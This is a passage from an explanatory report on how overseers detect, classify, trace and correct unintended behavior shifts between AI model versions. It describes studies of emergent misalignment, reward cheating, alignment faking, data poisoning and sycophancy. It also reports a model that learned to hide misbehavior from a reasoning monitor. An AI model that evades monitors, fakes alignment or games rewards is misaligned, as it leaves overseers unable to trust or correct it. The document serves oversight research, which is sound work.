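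These successes were exceptions. A comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model, and most of those that Jiralerspong and Bricken found didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. They narrowed these down by using automatically written descriptions to select the ones that sounded concerning. Somebody still has to decide what counts as concerning, which is part of the problem that diffing is supposed to solve. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that features unique to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe.

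The results also vary with the crosscoder's random starting point and training settings. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. An overseer who trains one crosscoder and finds nothing alarming may therefore have missed a feature that would appear in another run.

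*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, recommends treating any claim that a feature is unique to one model as a hypothesis. Training can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current tools can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. A feature can also be present without affecting what the model does, which is why the steering tests matter.

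The main limitation for overseeing updates is that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different companies. Anthropic suggests that their method could monitor updates and might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. But in the researchers' preliminary experiments, the method could struggle when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, as is common with successive chat models. They also had not tried it on a leading commercial model.

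Other internal methods may suit updates better. Barez and colleagues describe one that starts with a dictionary trained on the old model and continues training it in stages, first with the new data, then with the new model, and finally with both. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning, because neither the data nor the model produced them alone. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes working from the weights. It argues that fine-tuning concentrates behavioral changes in one dominant direction of the weight differences, so keeping only this direction can isolate a planted behavior.

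### Choosing a method

| | Access needed | Cost | False alarms | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical pipeline (Pope and colleagues) | Answers from both versions | About 9 cents per description, plus the answers | At most about 5% of reported differences, on average | Rare changes, and any that the prompts don't bring out |
| Investigating agent (Google DeepMind) | Live access to both versions | Up to 10 turns per run, 50 runs | Low when the models were identical | Unusual triggers, and changes that more obvious ones overshadow |
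| Next-token scores (Kocher and colleagues) | Full scores from both versions, same tokenizer | 30,000 positions, no training | Many tokens that mean little by themselves | Changes that don't favor particular words |
| Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Internal activations of both | Training on 100 million pairs, then checking thousands of features | Most unique features don't matter | Features that a given training run fails to learn |

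A customer or an outside auditor will usually be limited to the first two methods. The choice between them may depend on whether the old version still runs. A statistical pipeline can use answers that the customer saved before the update, but an agent makes up new questions as it goes, so it needs the old version to answer them.

A developer can use all of these methods and has good reason to combine them. An agent can find an odd behavior quickly, and a statistical test on new prompts can then establish whether it is real and how common it is. Internal methods are most useful for finding what the other two can't detect, such as an assumption about users that rarely appears explicitly in the model's output. But researchers have tested most of these methods on small open models or on differences they planted themselves. No one has shown what share of the real changes in a large commercial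 update any of them would find.

### Differences without reasons

An overseer can't use any of these methods to determine which changes the developer wanted. Google may have decided that Gemini 3 Pro should stop offering crisis helplines to people who ask about weapons, or the change may have come from training it to write shorter refusals. The model's answers would look the same either way. Anthropic makes the same point about the features in its comparison, which could come from deliberate training or from an accident of the data.

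Sanctioned changes will also appear on the list, often near the top because they are large. If version 5 of the example chat model refuses far fewer harmless questions, an agent may well spend most of its 50 runs rediscovering that. Pope and colleagues' software can partly prevent this by telling the model that proposes differences which themes it has already covered and asking for others. A developer could mark the declared changes as covered from the start and use the regression tests to check whether those changes stayed within their limits.

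## Deciding whether a shift was intended

Once an overseer has a list of real differences between two versions, each one still needs a classification. Five questions, asked in order, can supply it:

1. Did the change declaration list this shift?
2. Is the shift within the declared bounds?
3. Does it follow from a change that the company declared?
4. Does the behavior specification permit it?
5. Who may accept it now?

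If the answers to the first two questions are both yes, the change is sanctioned and the overseer can stop. Any other shift is drift, and the answers to the remaining questions can't make it sanctioned. The third question separates side effects from other drift and shows the developer where to look for a fix. The fourth helps the company decide whether to keep the new behavior, and the fifth prevents the people who trained the model from making that decision alone.

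### Five shifts in one update

Suppose the company in the earlier example had declared three changes for version 5 instead of one: fewer refusals of harmless requests, shorter answers, and more admissions of uncertainty. As before, the share of harmful requests the model answers may rise by at most 1 percentage point. The numbers are invented.

| Behavior | Declared change | Version 4 | Version 5 | Classification |
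|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Refuses harmless borderline requests | Down 6 to 10 points | 20% | 12% | Sanctioned |
| Average length of an answer | 10 to 20% shorter | 300 words | 198 words | Overshot; the excess is drift |
| Admits uncertainty on unanswerable questions | Up 10 to 20 points | 40% | 41% | Failed change |
| Uses bulleted lists | None | 15% | 32% | Drift, harmless |
| Answers harmful requests | None | 3% | 7% | Side effect |

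The fall in refusals needs no further discussion, but answers became 34% shorter, and the company had approved a cut of at most 20%. Nobody considered what a 34% cut would remove, so everyone's wish for shorter answers doesn't justify it. If version 5 now leaves out safety warnings, the specification probably also forbids the change.

The update was supposed to make the model admit uncertainty more often, but version 5 does so about as often as version 4 did. This is a shortfall rather than drift, because there is no difference between the versions. The overseer should first check that the test could have detected the improvement. With 2,000 questions for each version, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +4 points, which rules out the 10-point increase the company wanted. The example declaration requires blocking the release, which is harsh when users have lost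 nothing. A company could reasonably choose a milder rule for shortfalls, as long as it does so beforehand.

The bulleted lists are drift, but they don't break any written limit, and the specification probably allows them. Someone with authority could accept them under the conditions discussed below.

The last shift is unacceptable. Version 5 answers 350 of 5,000 harmful test requests, up from 150 for version 4. The likely cause is the declared cut in refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this effect. When it strengthened several internal directions associated with refusal, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The gap between the two was largest at intermediate strengths, so a developer has some, but not complete, freedom to adjust one more than the other.

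A plausible cause still needs testing, because the company trained version 5 in several ways at once and any of them might have made it more compliant.

### Building the update piece by piece

The most direct test is to rebuild the update without some of its components. Version 5 has three: examples of answering harmless borderline requests, a reward for brevity, and examples of admitting uncertainty. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight possible builds.

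*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation software, uses this design. It trains its eight builds separately, each with the same total training budget. For a chat model, neutral examples can take the place of a missing component, for the same reason that Kaplan used matched controls.

| Refusal examples | Brevity reward | Uncertainty examples | Words per answer | Admits uncertainty | Answers harmful requests |
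|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|---:|---:|
| | | | 300 | 40% | 3.0% |
| Yes | | | 298 | 40% | 6.9% |
| | Yes | | 256 | 38% | 3.1% |
| | | Yes | 303 | 55% | 2.9% |
| Yes | Yes | | 252 | 39% | 7.1% |
| Yes | | Yes | 299 | 54% | 6.8% |
| | Yes | Yes | 257 | 42% | 3.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 198 | 41% | 7.0% |

In the last column, the model answers about 7% of harmful requests whenever the refusal examples are present and about 3% whenever they are absent. The rise is a side effect of the declared cut in refusals, and the other components don't contribute to it.

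The failed change turns out to involve two components. The uncertainty examples work by themselves, raising admissions from 40% to 55%, but the brevity reward cancels most of the gain. To measure such an interaction, *CONCORD-Rec* takes the result with both components, subtracts the result with each one alone, and adds back the result with neither:

42 − 55 − 38 + 40 = −11 points

The two components together produce 11 points fewer admissions of uncertainty than their separate effects add up to. Perhaps a model rewarded for brevity learns to drop "I'm not sure" first.

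The excess shortening appears only when all three components are combined. The brevity reward shortens answers by about 15% alone and by 14 to 16% with either of the others, always within the declared bounds. If there were nothing beyond the effects of single components and pairs, the complete update would give

252 + 299 + 257 − 298 − 256 − 303 + 300 = 251 words

It actually gives 198, so the combination of all three removes another 53 words.

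A developer who tested each component alone would miss this effect, just as OpenAI's April 2025 changes to GPT-4o looked good when tested separately. Removing one component at a time from the finished update would reveal the effect but could mislead the developer about its cause. The length returns to 257 words without the refusal examples and to 252 without the uncertainty examples, so each set looks equally responsible. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a real effect of this kind in training data, where poisoned examples that do little or nothing alone can create a hidden behavior when combined with clean examples.

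Testing every combination doubles the number of builds with each added component, so ten components would need 1,024. A smaller plan uses builds with none of the components, all of them, each one alone, and all but one, leaving out each in turn. For three components, these are the same eight builds, but for ten there are 22. This plan can show that an interaction exists, but often not which components are involved.

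Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences. The three-way calculation combines eight noisy results instead of two, which doubles the standard error if each build is equally noisy. The developer then needs four times as many test questions for the same precision. Training is also random, so a surprising result is worth checking with a second run from a different random starting point.

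### Finding when the shift began

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, called checkpoints. Running the same test on each one shows when a behavior changed.

A coarse comparison covers whole stages of training. Google DeepMind compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with copies that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on the company's safety tests, so most of the safety-relevant traits were present before reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and doesn't claim that this holds for other model families. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, by contrast, found that the safety-relevant values of the open model Olmo 3 rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training, which teaches a model to favor one response in each pair it is shown.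 An overseer who compared only the first and last versions could miss the rise and fall.

Checkpoints can also narrow the search within a stage. Suppose the eight builds show that bulleted lists become common whenever the uncertainty examples are present. The company tests a checkpoint every 500 steps and finds lists in 15%, 15%, 16%, 25% and 32% of answers. The increase begins between the third and fourth checkpoints, just after the team added a second batch of examples from another supplier. Most of the answers in that batch use lists, so the team concludes that the batch caused the increase.

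This works because the data arrived in a known order. If the team had shuffled the two batches together, the checkpoints would show when the habit became large enough to measure, but not which batch caused it.

### Tracing a shift to training data

The responsible training examples often don't resemble the behavior they cause, so a developer needs more than a text search to find them. One approach compares gradients, which describe how training on an example would change each of the model's weights. If a training example and a harmful answer have similar gradients, training on the example makes the harmful answer more likely.

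Version 5's rise in harmful answers resembles a real case. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, describes how the company Goodfire investigated Ai2's training process. Preference training had improved the model's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the increase to training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. It could do this because Ai2 publishes the data, checkpoints and training recipe.

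Removing the suspicious data and retraining can confirm what caused a shift, but it works only sometimes. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that this significantly reduced harmful compliance in an earlier Olmo model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) removed the 20% of a public training dataset whose gradients best matched unsafe responses. The success rate of one automated attack on the resulting models fell by up to 22%, with little or no loss of capability. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tried many ways of choosing examples to remove, and none beat random choice for most behaviors. In one test, removing 10% of the data did nothing to stop a model from telling users "Your feelings are valid", although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words.

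An experiment by Google DeepMind suggests why. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disputed that the year was 2026. The researchers trained its base version on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data. The behavior persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared when the answers came from the models that Olmo's developers had used. The researchers then changed only the 734 examples whose answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with those from the other models removed the behavior, but deleting the examples had almost no effect, apparently because the model picked up the same tendency from the rest of Gemini's answers.

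A dataset may have contributed to a shift even if the shift persists after a developer removes that dataset. Where possible, the developer should also replace the suspicious answers with good answers to the same prompts, because this gives the model something different to learn.

### When the cause looks unrelated

Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehavior, shows that an overseer can't answer the third question by checking whether the shift resembles anything in the declaration.

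Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment pointing it out. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also began to praise Nazi ideology, suggest a contract killing to a user who was tired of her husband, and say that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

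Two controls helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the problem depended on the intent the answers seemed to show, not on the code alone.

In tests of an open model's checkpoints every ten training steps, models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, later than they began to differ in the code they wrote. Both trends then continued together, so stopping early wouldn't have kept the learned coding behavior while avoiding the misalignment.

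The cause of a shift can seem even less related to it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that wrote sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those sequences could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The leading explanation is that the model already contains something like a set of characters. Training on answers that a malicious or reckless character would give strengthens that character, which then affects answers on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on an open model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, the model already had a pattern of internal activity that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking this pattern throughout training reduced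 the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that model, but blocking the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf's model also did not show the original contrast between malicious and educational code. Models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on malicious code, though both rates were low.

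Other researchers are still working out why misalignment generalizes so broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the spread may be less surprising given how the original model represents the data. Models trained on different harmful tasks develop similar internal directions, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the same components produce the behavior. As recently as November, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) called the reason contested.

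An overseer can identify the responsible component without settling that debate. In the insecure-code experiment, comparing builds with and without the coding data would have been enough. Gradients can also help. Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 secure ones with the harmful answers that appeared after training. In one model, a random insecure example matched those answers better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In another, the figure was 60.4%, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

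### Predicting side effects before training

Finding these effects before training would take fewer resources. The experts whom Ye and colleagues tested did little better than chance at predicting them, but newer methods use the model itself to make the prediction.

In February 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed one that needs no training. They run the current model on the new dataset and average its internal activations into a single summary, h. They then ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of h to its normal activations, a:

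new activations = a + α × h

The number α controls the strength. If the data contain a hidden bias toward pandas, the altered model should name pandas as its favorite animal more often.

Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets that looked innocent but shifted a model's preferences. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge found nothing suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite:

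| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but doesn't indicate that Reagan would take over almost completely. The fourth is wrong, since the model's preference for New York nearly vanished.

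The method took about 10 to 27% as long as the fine-tuning it was meant to predict. But Wang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which value that will be. They also used datasets made up entirely of biased examples and left mixtures with ordinary data to future work. For now, the method is better suited to choosing which datasets to examine than to approving one for use.

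The effects of preference data may be easier to predict, because each pair shows which kind of answer training will favor. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) listed the internal features that were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen them. Across the dataset, their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, but 58% of the variation in changes that depended on the type of prompt.

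An overseer would often miss those context-specific changes. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes several from the same project (Goodfire sells the tool). Overall sycophancy barely changed, but the trained model began to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. It also gave more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them made up. Goodfire could only partly correct either behavior, even though it had found the data responsible. The model also became enthusiastic about a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change no release board would have thought to include in a declaration.

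Evidence is mixed on whether the side effects of training can be predicted. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which tried to use training data to predict changes in values, called its results somewhat inconclusive. A developer can add predicted side effects to the declaration as things to test, but having no predictions is no reason to test less.

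### Explaining the change instead of the new model

Knowing which component caused a shift doesn't explain what happened inside the model. Most tools for explaining a model examine one version at a time, but Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that a single version is the wrong thing to explain. A tool applied only to the new version can show what influences its answers, but not whether the same things influenced the old version's answers.

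They demonstrate the point by fine-tuning small open models on bad medical advice. Before the training, the smallest model recommended urgent care for 29% of urgent problems, and the training lowered that rate significantly. Training on correct advice produced no significant change. For one question about a headache, an analysis of the new model alone identified "headache" as the most influential word, but a comparison with the old model showed that the influence of "mild" had increased most. This fits the model's learned tendency to play down symptoms.

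Ciaperoni and colleagues then copied the old model's activity at one late layer into the new model. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points, while doing the same at an early layer had no significant effect. They suggest collecting such findings in a "transition report" that links each claim to its evidence and lists what remains unexplained.

One objection to looking for an internal explanation is that testing behavior is enough, and for classifying a shift it often is. The eight builds, for example, connect the harmful answers to the refusal examples without anyone looking inside the model. An internal explanation is more useful when the developer has to choose a fix or wants to know whether the problem could return in another form. Both approaches require access to the old version for comparison.

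### Approval after the fact

Suppose version 5 of a model starts using bulleted lists that nobody approved in advance, and users find them easier to read. A company that accepted only the changes it had declared before the update would have to train the model to stop using them.

There are good reasons to let an updated model keep a minor change that its developers didn't declare in advance, such as using a few more bullet points. Retraining costs money and may cause new drift, possibly worse than the extra bullets. Some improvements are also hard to foresee. And if every surprise blocked a release, developers would protect themselves by writing declarations vague enough to cover almost anything.

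A developer can call any result intended after seeing it. People who want to release a model can find a reason to like almost any change, for example by calling shorter answers "focused" or longer ones "thorough". Relabeling drift as intended also removes evidence of poor control over training from the record. A developer whose updates often have unexpected effects has poor control, even if the effects so far have been welcome.

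A company can keep the improvement and the information by recording such changes in a separate category, *accepted drift*. The term means a difference that nobody authorized in advance and that someone with authority later decided to keep. A few rules would make it harder to abuse:

- The shift must not break a limit in the declaration. The rise in harmful answers and the excess shortening are therefore ineligible, and the company has to follow its rule for failures.
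- Someone outside the training team decides, after a test on new questions confirms the size and benefit of the shift.
- The record gives the cause, or states that nobody found it. An unexplained improvement deserves more caution, because whatever caused it may have had other effects.
- The next declaration sets limits for the behavior, so that it can't keep moving without approval.

The cumulative ledger leaves accepted drift out of the total for authorized change. It records the 17-point rise in lists as unplanned, with a note that the company chose to keep it.

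A determined developer could still accept every change that stayed within the limits. But an auditor who saw three declared changes and 40 items of accepted drift would know how much of the update was unintended.

### When the specification changes too

The fourth question assumes that the behavior specification stays the same while the model changes, but companies sometimes revise both. Suppose version 4's specification called for prose unless the user asked for a list, and the company releases version 5 with a new edition that encourages lists. Version 5's lists then follow its specification, but the company may have planned the change, or it may have noticed the lists and edited the rule to match.

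Using a dated edition in the declaration prevents a quiet substitution, but the overseer still has to judge the new behavior. It helps to compare it with both editions:

| | New edition permits it | New edition forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old edition permits it** | The revision makes no difference | The model has not caught up with the new rule |
| **Old edition forbids it** | Check which came first, the new rule or the behavior | A violation under either edition |

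The lists belong in the lower left cell. If the company approved the new rule and declared the resulting change before training, the lists are sanctioned as long as they stay within bounds. If the company wrote the rule after seeing version 5's answers, the lists are at best accepted drift.

A late revision can be honest. Testing a new model can reveal that an old rule was bad, and the company should then be free to improve it. But the new rule should apply from the next update onward, and the record for version 5 should show that the behavior changed before the rule did.

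The dates are harder to interpret when the developer uses the specification in training, as OpenAI does, because editing the text can change what the model learns. Such a developer should treat the revision as one more component of the update and train separate builds with the old and new editions. If lists become common in both, the new rule didn't cause them, whatever its date.

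## Correcting a bad update without losing the evidence

Once an overseer has classified a shift as unwanted drift, the company can return users to the earlier version (a rollback), add an instruction to the system prompt, retrain the model, or accept the new behavior. A quick correction protects users, but it can destroy the evidence investigators need to find the cause. If nobody finds it, the fault may return in a later version.

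### Four ways to respond

| Response | Speed | What it corrects | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Hours to a day, if the old version is ready to run | Everything in the update, including the parts that worked | Nothing is lost if the company archives the withdrawn version |
| Prompt patch | Minutes to hours | The symptom, where the prompt applies | The weights survive, but later answers come from a different system |
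| Retraining | Usually days or weeks | The cause, if the company has found it | The company may overwrite the faulty weights and use up the tests that exposed the fault |
| Acceptance | Immediate | Nothing | Everything survives until the new behavior becomes the standard |

A rollback works quickly even if nobody knows what went wrong. But if the company later trains on the faulty version's answers, the fault can come back, as the goblin habit did. The company should label conversations from the faulty period so that the training team can exclude them.

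A prompt patch is faster than a rollback, but it leaves the tendency in the weights and doesn't help customers who use the model with their own system prompt. OpenAI used both in April 2025, changing the prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery while it prepared the rollback. Combining them is sensible, but complaints from before and after the patch are about different systems, so investigators need the exact time of the change to tell them apart.

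Retraining is the only one of the four that can remove a fault while keeping the update's improvements. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because a model can learn to pass a test without losing the tendency that the test exposed. Acceptance is appropriate for harmless drift, under the conditions in the previous section.

### The order of work

The company can protect both its users and the evidence by doing the work in this order:

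1. **Limit the harm.** Roll back, patch the prompt or switch the feature off. This should not wait for an explanation.
2. **Preserve.** Copy the faulty version and its records before anyone cleans up. Some of this has to happen during the first step, since an engineer who edits a prompt without saving the old text has already lost it.
3. **Reproduce.** Run the faulty version and the one before it on the same requests, away from users, until the fault appears reliably in one and not the other.
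4. **Repair.** Change the suspected cause, then run the tests that reproduced the fault and others that played no part in the repair.

Engineers are often tempted to skip the third step when they already have a likely fix. But if they never reproduced the fault, passing a test after the repair proves little, because the same test might have passed before it. Anthropic's token-selection bug, for example, could disappear when an engineer turned on debugging tools.

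### What to preserve

| Item | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the faulty version and its predecessor | To run both versions on new questions |
| Prompts, including text that other software adds | To see every instruction the model received |
| Serving configuration | To reproduce faults that depend on the hardware, rounding or reasoning setting |
| Random seeds | To replay an answer or a training run as closely as possible |
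| Training data record | To find out which examples the model saw, in what order, and who supplied them |
| Test outputs | To score the old answers again with a different judge |
| User reports, with times | To find conditions that the company's tests didn't cover |
| Approvals | To establish what was authorized, by whom, and which doubts testers raised |

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its apparently random choices. Reusing a seed helps to repeat an answer, but small rounding differences in the serving software can still change it.

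If a company deletes the weights of a faulty model, retraining with the same data and code may not reproduce the fault. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data with different random seeds to study when an unwanted persona would reappear. Under one of their test prompts, some copies never showed the persona and others showed it up to 90% of the time. A company that released and then deleted one of the bad copies might retrain, get a good one, and conclude that nothing was wrong with the data.

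The company should also record a checksum of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. An outside auditor who received the checksums at the time of the incident can later confirm that the archive is the original.

### Deleted and overwritten versions

The simplest way to lose evidence is to delete the faulty version or overwrite it with its replacement. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the version it withdrew.

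Anthropic has made the clearest promise to keep old weights. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers every publicly released model, and every model with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is that researchers can learn from comparing past models with current ones. Anthropic also promises to keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use.

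The promise doesn't mention versions withdrawn because of a fault. Read literally, it covers those that reached the public, but probably not a candidate that failed its tests and that few employees used. It also covers only weights and the retirement report. An archive of weights alone would not have preserved the 2025 faults in Claude's serving software, which is separate from the weights.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but points out that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

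An outside auditor who wants to compare a new version with an old one needs to be able to use the old model, and a company can keep a model's weights without giving outsiders that access. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on January 5, 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat product, and to developers on request. It made no such commitment for other models.

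OpenAI does not appear to have made a comparable public promise. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 but leave developers' access unchanged for the time being. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), the oldest developer snapshot, from May 2024, was then due to shut down on October 23. The article also describes a GPT-4o supporter's proposal that OpenAI adopt an archive policy and release the weights of models it no longer develops, without the training data or methods. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer made a more modest request for a clear policy on what happens to retired weights and a record of each model's behavior and known limitations.

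### Monitoring that comes to treat the fault as normal

Evidence can also disappear even when every file is kept. Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when today's figure differs from a recent average. After an update, that average gradually comes to reflect the new version's behavior, so the alarm stops even though nobody has fixed anything.

Suppose 4% of a model's answers contain flattery, and an update raises the share to 10%. The alarm sounds when the daily rate is more than 3 percentage points above the average of the previous 28 days. After *k* days of faulty behavior, the gap is

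10 − (4 + 6 × k/28) = 6 × (1 − k/28)

The gap is 6 points on the first day. It falls to 3 points after 14 days, so the alarm stops, and to zero after 28. A manager who checks the dashboard a month later sees a steady line. If the company then repairs the model, the dashboard shows a sudden fall in flattery, which may look like a new anomaly.

An engineer can produce the same result in an afternoon by resetting the averages after a release to silence alarms that the update seems to have caused. A moving average is still useful for catching sudden failures, but the company should plot a second line beside it that moves only when someone approves a change. This line shows the anchor version's rate, adjusted for authorized changes, as in the cumulative ledger.

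### Training on the test that exposed the fault

The third way to lose evidence is to train the model on the test that revealed the problem. The model then passes the test, but the cause may remain, and the company no longer has a way to detect it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found an example in a realistic training process (summarized by Kaplan in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). A model learned to cheat on its rewards in coding tasks and then became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned. The researchers gave it more safety training with chat-style prompts, and misalignment on the chat tests fell to zero. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, where the model carried out a task over several steps.

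An overseer with only chat tests would have approved that repair. Writing new chat questions probably wouldn't have helped, because the model had learned to behave well in chats generally. The tests needed to use a different kind of task from the training.

Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used one model to monitor another's written reasoning and penalized the second model whenever the monitor detected misbehavior. The penalized model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

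### What a repaired model can still do

In a follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues tested several repairs on models that had become broadly misaligned from learning to write insecure code. In the experiment closest to a real correction, they trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 further examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

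The repair removed most of the problem. Diluting the bad data with good data during training was much less effective. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 25% of the time with the coding prompt.

It can be hard to guess what triggers misaligned behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip. An investigator who had kept the training data would have known to test prompts about fish.

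The follow-up also qualifies an earlier control result. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples still looked aligned on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the request resembled the teaching examples. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

A prompt patch meant to suppress a behavior can bring it back. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes a bad behavior seem requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced broad misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to data that teaches a model to answer as Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".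 The trained models almost never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did when given the training instruction, and many did even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A company that adds a prohibition to its prompt should therefore test it like any other change.

These experiments used small-scale fine-tuning, and the effect was weaker under more realistic conditions. With a different dataset, the rate under the training instruction was 21.6% when GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's answers and 11.6% when it was trained on its own. Nobody has tested the follow-up's findings in a full reinforcement learning process.

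### Keeping some tests out of training

Version 5 of the example chat model answered 7% of harmful requests, compared with 3% for version 4. Suppose the company trains it to refuse and then runs three tests, with these invented results:

| Harmful requests answered | Version 4 | Version 5 | Repaired version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests used in the repair | 3% | 7% | 0.5% |
| New chat requests of the same kinds | 3% | 7% | 3% |
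| Similar requests within agent tasks | 4% | 9% | 8% |

The first row shows only that the training worked on its own examples. The second shows that the model also refuses chat requests that were not in the training examples. The third shows that the repair barely reached agent tasks, where 4 of the 5 added percentage points remain. The company would need to hold out an entire kind of task, as well as a random selection of questions, to discover that the repair had not carried over.

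A better repair would address the cause. The company had used eight trial builds to link the rise to one set of training examples, so it can replace those examples and rebuild without using the harmful requests in training.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a bad repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tries ten bad repairs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. As with the tests in the change declaration, someone outside the team should hold a final set, which the team uses only once. Similarly, if OpenAI uses some of the sycophancy evaluations it added after April 2025 as training rewards, it needs others that it never trains on.

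### The EU rule against altering the system

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities and investigate it without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. To preserve evidence, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

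The provider needs to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. It can send an incomplete first report and follow up later. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The rule's scope is less clear. The article restricts investigations that alter the system, so a provider could argue that an emergency rollback is a protective measure and falls outside it. The European Commission's *DRAFT GUIDANCE ARTICLE 73 AI ACT* (2025) is broader and requires notice before any change that could impair the assessment. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring and modified logs, so a rollback would probably count. The safest course is to notify the authorities and roll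 back immediately afterwards, with the withdrawn version archived.

The rule covers only serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's examples of the last category include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender. For medical devices, this article requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches. Most drift in a chat model, including flattery and references to goblins, would not qualify.

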